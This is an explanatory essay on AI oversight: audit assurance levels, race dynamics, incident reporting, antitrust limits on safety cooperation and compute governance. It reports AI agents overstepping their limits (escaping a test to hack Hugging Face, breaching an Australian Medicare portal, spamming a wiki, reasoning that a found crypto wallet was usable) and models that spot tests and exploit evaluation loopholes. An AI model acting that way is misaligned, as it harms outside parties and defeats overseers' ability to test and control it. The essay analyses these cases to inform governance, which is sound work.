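In practice outsiders see much less than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most outside testers could only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as the public can, and they tested it once even though companies kept changing their systems. The paper, co-written by three Cambridge researchers, proposes four levels of assurance to show how far an audit can be trusted. The lowest level takes weeks or a few months and relies heavily on what the company provides.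 The second takes months at least and includes interviews with staff and samples of the training logs. Both can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch a deliberate lie. Only the fourth level would let auditors rule out serious deception, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

An accurate audit can also mislead. The pathogen tests might be sound while the company's engineers use a more capable, unreleased model. The company might protect its public service well but store the model carelessly, so a thief could copy it and run it without filters.

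"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) anticipated part of this problem. Narrow claims are easier to verify, but people mostly care about broad ones. An auditor can check what happened in March more easily than the claim that "the model is safe", which covers every user and every situation. The paper adds that people may never check a claim even if they could, and that the victims of a false claim may lack the power to do anything about it. It concludes that regulation will have to make developers produce evidence. I would put more weight on this conclusion than on any of the paper's ten mechanisms, because a company with something to hide has little reason to volunteer for an audit.

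### Why checks might help rivals to be careful

Some developers would like to spend longer on safety but fear that a competitor will overtake them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) analyses this as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each expects to gain by cutting corners. All three authors worked at OpenAI. Their model has two companies, and the invented numbers below show what one of them gets.

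| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 8 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 10 | 3 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival is careful. Being careful is then worth 8*p* on average, and cutting corners is worth 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 7*p* + 3. Since *p* can't exceed 1, cutting corners is always worth more. Both companies therefore cut corners and get 3 each, when they could have had 8 each by being careful. Trust alone doesn't solve this, because even a company certain that its rival will be careful would prefer 10 to 8.

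Now suppose that auditors expose a company that cuts corners, and that fines and lost customers reduce its reward for being the only one to do so from 10 to 6. Cutting corners is now worth 3*p* + 3, and being careful pays more whenever *p* is above 0.6. If customers and regulators don't act on the auditors' findings, the reward stays at 10. Evidence of the rival's testing can also raise *p*, because it gives a company reason to believe that the rival isn't cutting corners.

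Askell and colleagues present this as a pessimistic scenario. It assumes that being first is valuable, although companies that enter a market later often do better, and it treats a long series of choices as a single one. Repetition makes cooperation easier, because a company that cheats can expect the others to retaliate later. But they argue that cooperation is harder when the leaders are close together. An audit that revealed a rival to be only weeks behind might therefore increase the pressure it was supposed to relieve, which is a reason to publish evidence about safety work without details of a model's abilities. Competition law may also restrict what rivals can agree on, which the 2020 report covers in an appendix.

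Another appendix applies the argument to arms control, where the problem is harder because no court or regulator can force a state to comply. States mostly enforce these agreements by threatening to build the weapon themselves if others do. When they can't see what their rivals are doing, they may assume their rivals are building it and start building it in secret themselves.

Early twentieth-century arms control rules on submarines, aerial bombing and poison gas failed in wartime, while later agreements on blinding lasers and anti-ballistic missile systems had more success. The 2020 authors expect agreements to work better when the line between permitted and forbidden weapons is clear, the weapon is more horrible than useful, states can check on each other, and few states need to take part. AI does badly on several of these conditions because it is widely available and much the same software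 can have civilian and military uses. The authors therefore think a general ban on military AI is unlikely to succeed, but limits on particular uses might if states can verify them.

The appendix also gives a reason to care about hardware, which is that chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and track, and each can do only so many calculations per second. Anyone can copy code or a trained model at almost no cost. The authors call the idea exploratory and don't claim to know what such inspections would look like.

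### The shorter version in *Science*

In December 2021, *Science* published a summary and update of the report, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021). Avin was the lead author this time, and four of the twelve authors had Cambridge affiliations. The article kept seven of the report's ten mechanisms and dropped all three that concerned hardware, without explaining why. Space may have been the reason, as the article runs to only a few pages. The omission matters in the pathogen example, because remote attestation was one of the few ways to show that the released model was the tested one.

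Avin and colleagues also regrouped the remaining mechanisms. They classed red teaming, audit trails, interpretability and privacy-preserving techniques as things developers do to improve their own practice, and audits, bounties and incident sharing as ways for outsiders to judge developers and inform the public. This grouping is better for anyone deciding what to believe, because a company's own red team is not independent of the company. Avin and colleagues allow for independent red teams as well, partly because these could ease concerns about competition law.

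The emphasis moved from verifying claims to deciding whom to trust. The authors wanted developers to be able to earn trust "if they are trustworthy". They distinguished trust in a machine, which depends on its reliability, from trust in people, which also depends on their motives, and acknowledged that their mechanisms do little to reveal motives. They were also firmer than the 2020 report in saying that an audit builds trust only if people trust the auditor and failing has real consequences.

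By then there had been some progress. In July 2021 Twitter had offered bounties for finding bias in the algorithm that cropped users' photos. The European Commission had proposed an AI law with provisions for incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors, and Avin and colleagues presented their mechanisms as a way to make such regulation effective.

Belfield responded to the worry that these checks would hurt business in the University of Cambridge's announcement of the article, saying that the car and drug industries "manage it perfectly well". They do so largely because the law requires it. The United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

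## Which of the proposed checks exist today?

By December 2026 all ten mechanisms existed in some form, but few let outsiders test developers' claims. One reason is that in 2020 Brundage and colleagues asked for small first steps, such as a task force to study audits and a bounty pilot, which a company or government can take without giving the public much evidence.

The 2020 report may not have caused any of this. Software companies already paid bug bounties, for instance, and chipmakers had commercial reasons to sell secure hardware. The clearest connection is in auditing, because Miles Brundage, the report's first author, later founded an institute devoted to it, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

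| Mechanism | State in December 2026 | Value to outsiders so far |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | A few early examples, and promises from six companies | Low |
| Red teaming | Routine at the largest developers, often with outside testers | Moderate |
| Bounties | Common for security flaws, occasional for dangerous model behaviour | Low |
| Incident sharing | 19 published cases from OpenAI, and reporting laws in three US states | Moderate, but reports come late |
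| Audit trails | Very large internal logs that outsiders rarely see | Low |
| Interpretability | Some use in tests before release | Low |
| Privacy-preserving techniques | Working tools that reduce performance | Low |
| Secure hardware | On sale in AI chips, with known weaknesses | Low |
| Compute measurement | Totals for some models, detailed accounts for few | Low |
| Academic compute | Public supercomputers in several countries | Moderate for open models, low for closed ones |

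### Audits

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on some deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

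The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards, which the companies will set themselves. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, their job is to "monitor model safety". That could mean reading a company's test reports or examining its unreleased models, and which of these they do matters more than the deadline.

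The accord might later become law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering binding rules. However, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president had praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Some US states have gone further than the federal government, mostly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The National Law Review reports that the framework must cover the use of independent evaluators. But according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. A company could apparently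 comply while making very little use of outside evaluators, as long as it disclosed this. New York and Illinois have also passed laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The European Union comes closer to requiring outside checks. Companies can sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign are expected to get independent evaluations of the riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator after searching for one.

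A few reviews already resemble audits. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They want that level to become the minimum for frontier AI generally, and the second level to be the near-term goal for the leading companies. The White House accord does not set a required level for any of its deadlines.

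### Red teaming and bounties

Red teaming is now normal at the largest developers, and outsiders do some of it. In a submission to the OECD, OpenAI described work with the British and American government institutes and with two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues aims its developer doesn't share, and METR tested how well o1 could act autonomously and do AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's models.

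AI developers still largely decide how much outside testing happens and what the public learns about it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company uses outside experts' feedback "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues found that developers often leave out how the tests worked and sometimes don't name the testers, so nobody can ask them for details.

Testing has also become harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous ability could therefore go undetected before release. More red teaming won't necessarily fix this if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

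Some testing happens in public. Gray Swan, a security startup, runs an arena where anyone can try to make AI models break their rules, and it publishes leaderboards of the results.

However, many of the worst incidents of 2026 happened inside companies, with models still in training or testing. Outside testers can't access those models without the developer's help.

Bounties for ordinary security flaws are well established, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. But security flaws and jailbreaks still go through different channels. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its policy on security vulnerabilities and tells people to report them elsewhere. Bounties for finding bias, which Twitter tried in 2021, remain rare.

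### Incident reports

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026. Most happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four cases it added that week all happened in June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September.

Outsiders helped get these reports published. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It did not mention then a second episode, in which its agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings in September. OpenAI then admitted that it had not disclosed the episode,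 according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

Later that month OpenAI released six cases and a framework for disclosing more. Forlini (2026) noted in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the framework is voluntary and lets the company withhold cases. But an analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) called it a step in the right direction because it could push other developers to do the same.

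The published cases are a small sample. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to Parekh's *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026), which cites Axios. Many of these may be trivial, but outsiders can't tell how OpenAI chose the 19 cases it published.

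The clearest example of late disclosure comes from Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff knew. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

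Australia's prime minister complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Some of the later delay occurred on the Australian side. OpenAI emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where the message sat for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. An agreed recipient for such reports would have helped, but the neutral body proposed in 2020 was meant for sharing lessons between companies, not for warning victims.

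A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't read its logs for two months hasn't missed the deadline.

The Medicare breach would probably not have counted as a critical incident anyway. According to the law firm O’Melveny’s summary of the definition, a loss of control is a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. California said that even the Hugging Face hack fell below the threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety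 law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The threshold defeats some of the law's purpose. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and they call for California to ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. The law mostly leaves out near misses, which are some of the best evidence available.

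### Logs, explanations and private data

The Medicare case also illustrates the state of audit trails. OpenAI found the breach by looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so its records were good enough to reconstruct what an agent had done two months earlier. But it had not examined them in time, and people outside the company couldn't examine them at all. The researchers who investigated the German wiki had to rely on the wiki's records.

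The 2020 report recommended common standards for such logs. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as some hiring software, to record events automatically, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

Interpretability research has produced some evidence that would be useful to auditors. In 2025 Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model and found representations associated with being tested. When the researchers suppressed some of these, the model misbehaved more often. Such findings help with the problem of models that behave well only when observed. However, Anthropic was studying its own model, and Brundage and colleagues report that outside access to models' internals remains very limited.

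Outsiders more often see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while it works. In one case OpenAI published, a model questioned whether it had permission to use a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online to pay for something, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Such reasoning is easy to follow, but it may leave out things that affected the model's behaviour, and OpenAI chose which logs to publish.

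Privacy-preserving techniques work, but they still reduce a model's performance, as the 2020 report described. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy. Google judged it comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier, a gap that few companies would accept in their best product.

### Chips and computing power

Companies have largely carried out one recommendation, secure hardware. Nvidia has sold AI chips with secure enclaves and remote attestation since its H100 generation. But in October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from secure processors and forge attestations.

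The attack requires physical access to the machine. A customer who is worried about remote hackers and trusts the data centre can tolerate this weakness. It is a serious problem for checking whether an AI developer is honest, because the developer may control the data centre.

Compute measurement has advanced mainly through laws that require developers to know roughly how much compute a training run uses in total. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came closer to the detailed account that the 2020 report requested. It broke down the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train its V3 model by stage of training, but left out the chip-hours used for earlier research and experiments, which an auditor would need to look for an undeclared project.

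Universities have more computing power than they did in 2020. The United States began piloting a national research resource in 2024, and Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, in 2025. California plans a public cluster called CalCompute, but a report on how to govern it isn't due until January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. These machines let academics test models that anyone can download, but they don't help much with claims about a closed model, because the developer won't hand over a copy.

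### Objections to auditing

The most familiar complaint is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that before the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, auditors earned much of their income from a few large clients. Frontier AI has so few developers that its auditors could easily depend on a few clients in the same way. The paper proposes making auditors disclose financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, creating a public-interest body to audit the auditors, and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry.

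Government audits would avoid the payment problem, but Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They think governments would struggle to keep enough experts and would gain too much power over AI. They are not neutral, because several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, and one, Dean Ball, has since joined OpenAI. Still, the argument about expertise is plausible, and a government that wants to win a contest over AI has its own reasons to be lenient.

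A second objection is that auditors don't see enough to justify their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would label each audit with its level of assurance and have its findings expire when the system changes. This is sensible, but it relies on people reading the label. Investors in ordinary companies often believe that an audit rules out fraud, though accountants promise much less.

Finally, checks may improve a company's reputation without changing its conduct. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but publishing a framework is much easier than following it. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised.

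If OpenAI's incident reports are accurate, investigating incidents did change its conduct. OpenAI said in them that it had blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. An auditor with network records could check both statements, so they would be a good first test for whoever OpenAI hires by 31 December.

### The most and least progress

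Red teaming is the most developed check, because the largest developers do it routinely and outsiders can repeat some of the tests. Incident sharing advanced fastest in 2026, prompted by a series of hacks. Secure hardware has also advanced greatly as a product, but much less as a way to check on the company that owns it.

Detailed compute measurement and shared standards for audit trails have made very little progress. Both would show outsiders what happens inside a company, where most of the recent incidents began. Progress on auditing is harder to judge, because it has the strongest promises of the ten proposed checks but almost nobody has seen results from them yet.

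## Can rival AI companies agree on safety without breaking competition law?

Some safety measures only work if competing companies act together. A company can't learn from a rival's accident unless the rival reports it, and it may refuse to slow down unless the others do too. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists to stop rivals from making deals that harm their customers. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, they can charge more for each loaf. AI companies that agree to build their next models more slowly may have much better reasons, but their agreement is similar in form.

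### The rules in Europe and the United States

In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined this conflict under European Union law. Shin-Shin Hua was an antitrust lawyer at British Telecom and an affiliate of CSER. EU law applies even to companies in California if their conduct affects trade in the EU. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to stop the conduct, and people who lost money as a result can sue.

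Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. An informal understanding counts as an agreement, and the companies break the law by reaching it, even if they never carry it out. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are so likely to do harm that the European Commission doesn't have to prove they had any effect. Lawyers call these restrictions "by object".

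Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if the companies can show that it meets four conditions:

- It improves products or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It restricts competition no more than necessary.
- It does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

The American counterpart is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". US courts treat price-fixing and output limits between rivals as illegal "per se", whatever the reason for them. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

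Brundage and colleagues discussed American antitrust law in an appendix to their 2020 report on checking developers' claims. US courts mostly ask whether a practice is good or bad for consumers, so companies have some room to defend cooperation that makes products safer. But they also cite a 1978 case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies wanting to cooperate set up antitrust procedures.

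### Fourteen ways to cooperate

Hua and Belfield examined fourteen proposals for cooperation between AI companies, many from the 2020 report. The table groups them by legal problem.

| Proposal | Legal problem | Suggested design |
|---|---|---|
| Assist Clause (a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI) | Rivals agree not to compete | Each company decides alone, and moves staff to safety research instead of closing down |
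| Windfall Clause (a promise to give away part of any enormous profits) | Companies might hold back growth to avoid paying, though the risk is low | No side deal with rivals, and payments that rise in steps |
| Monitoring each other, shared red teaming, incident sharing, compute accounting | Rivals learn about each other's research plans or costs | An independent body collects the information and removes sensitive details |
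| A "heads-up" to rivals before a release | It reveals plans and gives rivals a chance to agree on a delay | A standards body reviews the release against fixed criteria |
| Lending staff to a rival | Secrets leak | Strict contracts, and work only on safety |
| Third-party audits, bounties | The auditor or bounty hunter may pass secrets between rivals | Independent auditors, and as little disclosure as possible |
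| Common standards for secure chips, benchmarks and audit trails | Incumbents may shut out newcomers | Voluntary standards, with fair access for everyone |
| Publication norms | A ban on publishing may limit output | Advice, redaction or release to a trusted group |

Most of these look manageable. The riskiest are those that lead companies to hold back products or research, because a regulator could treat them as restrictions by object.

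OpenAI put the Assist Clause in its charter in 2018. A company that makes such a promise independently has no agreement with anyone, so Article 101 doesn't apply. But if its rivals publish similar promises in response, the Commission might see the exchange of announcements as a common understanding. In 2016 it took a similar preliminary view of container shipping companies that publicly announced future price rises. Hua and Belfield therefore advised AI companies not to persuade their competitors to adopt the clause.

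Their most common suggestion is to use an independent third party, but it has to be more than a go-between. An EU court upheld a decision against AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had helped run a cartel in organic peroxides, even though the consultancy didn't sell the chemicals itself.

A harder problem is that competition lawyers generally think a race between companies is good for customers. Companies that want to slow the race would need evidence that it makes AI less safe. They would also face what Hua and Belfield call a catch-22, because an agreement that leaves more competition in place is more likely to be lawful but does less to slow the race. Hua and Belfield recommend dampening the race while leaving some viable competitors, but it is not obvious that this is possible, since one reckless competitor may be enough to keep everyone else racing.

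### Three laboratories agree to wait

Suppose three laboratories with a combined 70% of the market sign a contract under which none of them will train a larger model until its current one passes a test of whether it tries to switch off its own monitoring software.

The contract is clearly an agreement under competition law, and a handshake would have been one too. It would count as an agreement from the day the laboratories signed it, even if all three models passed the next morning and no laboratory waited. If the laboratories sell to Europeans, EU law probably applies.

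The Commission might well then call the contract a restriction by object, because it delays new products. The laboratories could still try to use Article 101(3), although Hua and Belfield think this rarely works for such agreements. The laboratories would have to show that waiting makes the models safer. The Commission has accepted safety as a benefit before, when it allowed two glass makers to develop a safer type of car glass together, but that venture brought a product to market sooner, while this contract delays products.

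The requirement to benefit consumers is especially awkward. According to Hua and Belfield, whether an agreement meets it depends on the overall effect on people who use the product. An AI catastrophe could kill millions of people who had never used the model, and the test gives little weight to protecting them.

The laboratories would also have to explain why audits, or deciding separately to wait, wouldn't achieve the same thing. Finally, they could point to the companies that make up the other 30% of the market as evidence that competition survives, but those companies would still be training larger models.

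An American court might never reach these questions. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that it could treat a formal pause as a limit on output and condemn it per se. Even under the rule of reason, the laboratories would have to deal with the 1978 case, in which engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company could face years of litigation before it knew whether the court agreed, and it would have to pay triple damages if it lost.

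Now suppose the laboratories cancel the contract and each hires the same independent auditor. The auditor publishes the test, offers it to every developer on the same terms, and announces who passed without revealing how the models work. Each laboratory then decides for itself whether to wait. This is much safer legally, because no laboratory has promised a rival anything. Felstead thinks much of the risk would return if the auditor's contracts forced all three to stop whenever one model failed.

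The legally safer version is also weaker, since a laboratory that fails the test can continue training. The features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are good evidence of an illegal agreement. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at a defined threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He doesn't expect Congress to pass one soon.

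### The slowdown lawsuit

A similar dispute reached a court in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued all four companies, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

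The plaintiffs object to companies taking what they call the "shortcut" of agreeing with each other to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Hua and Belfield drew a similar line five years earlier, and their warning about public announcements now looks prescient.

The lawsuit is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement at all. Executives can endorse an essay without agreeing with each other on what their companies will do. Altman, for example, welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, which is not a promise to delay a model. Anthropic had come closer to making an offer earlier in the year, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A regulator might see that statement as an invitation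 to coordinate.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. He wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work on safety assurances.

Both positions are reasonable if they refer to different kinds of cooperation. Companies can go ahead with audits, published incident reports and open standards without a waiver if they design them carefully. Rivals already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that few details of how this works are public. Discussing when everyone will stop training is much riskier, and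 a waiver would help most there.

But a waiver might not help enough. If it were only a promise by federal agencies not to prosecute, subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue. It wouldn't bind the European Commission either. Protection from American lawsuits would probably require an act of Congress, and Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

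Guidance from regulators is more realistic. The US agencies have had no general guidelines on cooperation between competitors since they withdrew the old ones in 2024, though they have opened an inquiry into new ones. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason instead of treating it as illegal per se. Guidance could make companies less nervous about sharing test results. It seems less likely to protect a binding pause, which courts could still find illegal.

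### Could safety be a cover for a cartel?

Hawley worries that AI companies would use an exemption to collude and stifle competition. As a precedent, Hua and Belfield cite a 2011 case in which detergent makers began cooperating on an environmental goal and ended up forming a cartel. They also warn that large AI companies could write publication norms that hold back a rival's research more than their own.

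A pause could also serve companies' commercial interests. The leading company might want everyone to stop while it is ahead, and a company short of money might welcome an excuse to spend less on training. Both could have these motives and still be honest about the danger. A safety test could also be so expensive that only the companies that designed it could afford it.

Roger Alford, a former US antitrust official, goes further, arguing in *AI Antitrust Enforcement Supports Consumers, National Security* that healthy competition will create the right pace for developing safe AI. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, since a business will stop paying for a model that deletes its files. It is less convincing for harms to other people, because a customer may be happy with a model that helps somebody else build a weapon.

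The danger of a cartel is a good reason to refuse a general exemption, which Felstead also rejects. It is a weaker objection to a narrow exemption that has published terms, an outside auditor and an end date, and that excludes any discussion of prices or customers. Regulators could at least check whether the companies were complying with its terms.

### Few companies at every step

Collusion is easier when a market has few sellers, and many markets besides AI models have few. In *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Belfield and Hua argued that competition authorities had paid too little attention to compute. They divided its supply chain into five steps: designing chips, manufacturing them, assembling and testing them, renting them out through cloud services, and training large models.

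One Dutch company, ASML, made all of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. Only Intel, Samsung and TSMC could manufacture advanced chips, and only TSMC could make the best ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 61% of the cloud market. Chipmaking was hard to enter because an advanced factory cost around $10 billion and took years to build.

The essay gave Intel 62% of the market for graphics processors, the type of chip used to train AI, and Nvidia only 20%. These figures are of little use for judging the market for AI chips, probably because they include the basic graphics chips in ordinary PCs. Narechania (2025), in *The AI Technology Stack*, names Nvidia as a dominant chip designer.

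Belfield and Hua saw a role for all four main branches of competition law. Authorities could examine mergers, stop dominant cloud companies from tying customers to their services, limit government subsidies for chip factories, and watch for collusion, including agreements on secure hardware that shut out new chipmakers. Makers of memory chips have formed a cartel before, as the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) notes. The report also shows that the subject is less neglected than it was in 2022.

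The essay's most useful argument is that regulators can deal with compute more easily than with the other things that make an AI company powerful. An authority can count two companies' chips, but comparing the value of their data or staff is hard. Remedies are also easier, because an authority can order a company to sell a data centre, whereas researchers transferred to a competitor can resign.

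## Why does computing power give governments a hold on AI?

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made Belfield and Hua's point that regulators can count chips part of a much broader argument. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that compute is easier for a government to monitor and restrict than anything else a developer needs to build an AI system. Belfield was one of the paper's three corresponding authors. Four of the 19 authors had Cambridge affiliations, and five worked for OpenAI, one of the companies that such restrictions would affect.

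Developers need data for a model to learn from, algorithms that determine how it learns, and compute to carry out the calculations. All three depend on skilled people. Compute deserves special attention partly because developers have relied on it heavily. The amount they used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew roughly 350-million-fold in 13 years. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips.

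Developers spent the money because adding compute improved their models. "Scaling laws" describe how a model's overall errors decline steadily as developers add compute and data, but they are less reliable for predicting any particular skill.

### The size of a training run

The compute needed to train a large language model is approximately

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the active ones are those it uses on a given piece of text. Tokens are words or parts of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which makes six.

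A model with 10¹² active parameters and 2 × 10¹³ tokens of training data therefore needs

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. A single chip would take roughly 9,500 years. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the developer needs

1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 35,000 chips.

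Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute on this scale governable: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain.

### Detectability

Servers for 35,000 H100 chips draw about 45 megawatts, not counting cooling. A data centre of this kind can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its owner needs permits and a large power connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023.

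Outsiders can now find such data centres and roughly measure them. For the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye studied satellite images of a campus in Inner Mongolia (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). They used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much power its computers could use. They excluded one zone because it had too little cooling for AI chips. In the others, water vapour and moving fans suggested that most of the buildings were running.

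Using estimates of Huawei's chip sales, Cottier and Bye then worked out which chips were probably inside. They estimated the site's computing power as equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The interval is wide but still precise enough to distinguish a major AI site from a minor one.

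Satellite images don't show whether a data centre is training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing ordinary computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its compute without something like a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

A developer could also divide a training run between several sites. Ten sites with 3,500 chips each would draw about 4.5 megawatts apiece and attract much less attention. But the chips have to exchange results constantly, which is harder over long distances. Sastry and colleagues warned that progress on this problem would make compute harder to govern.

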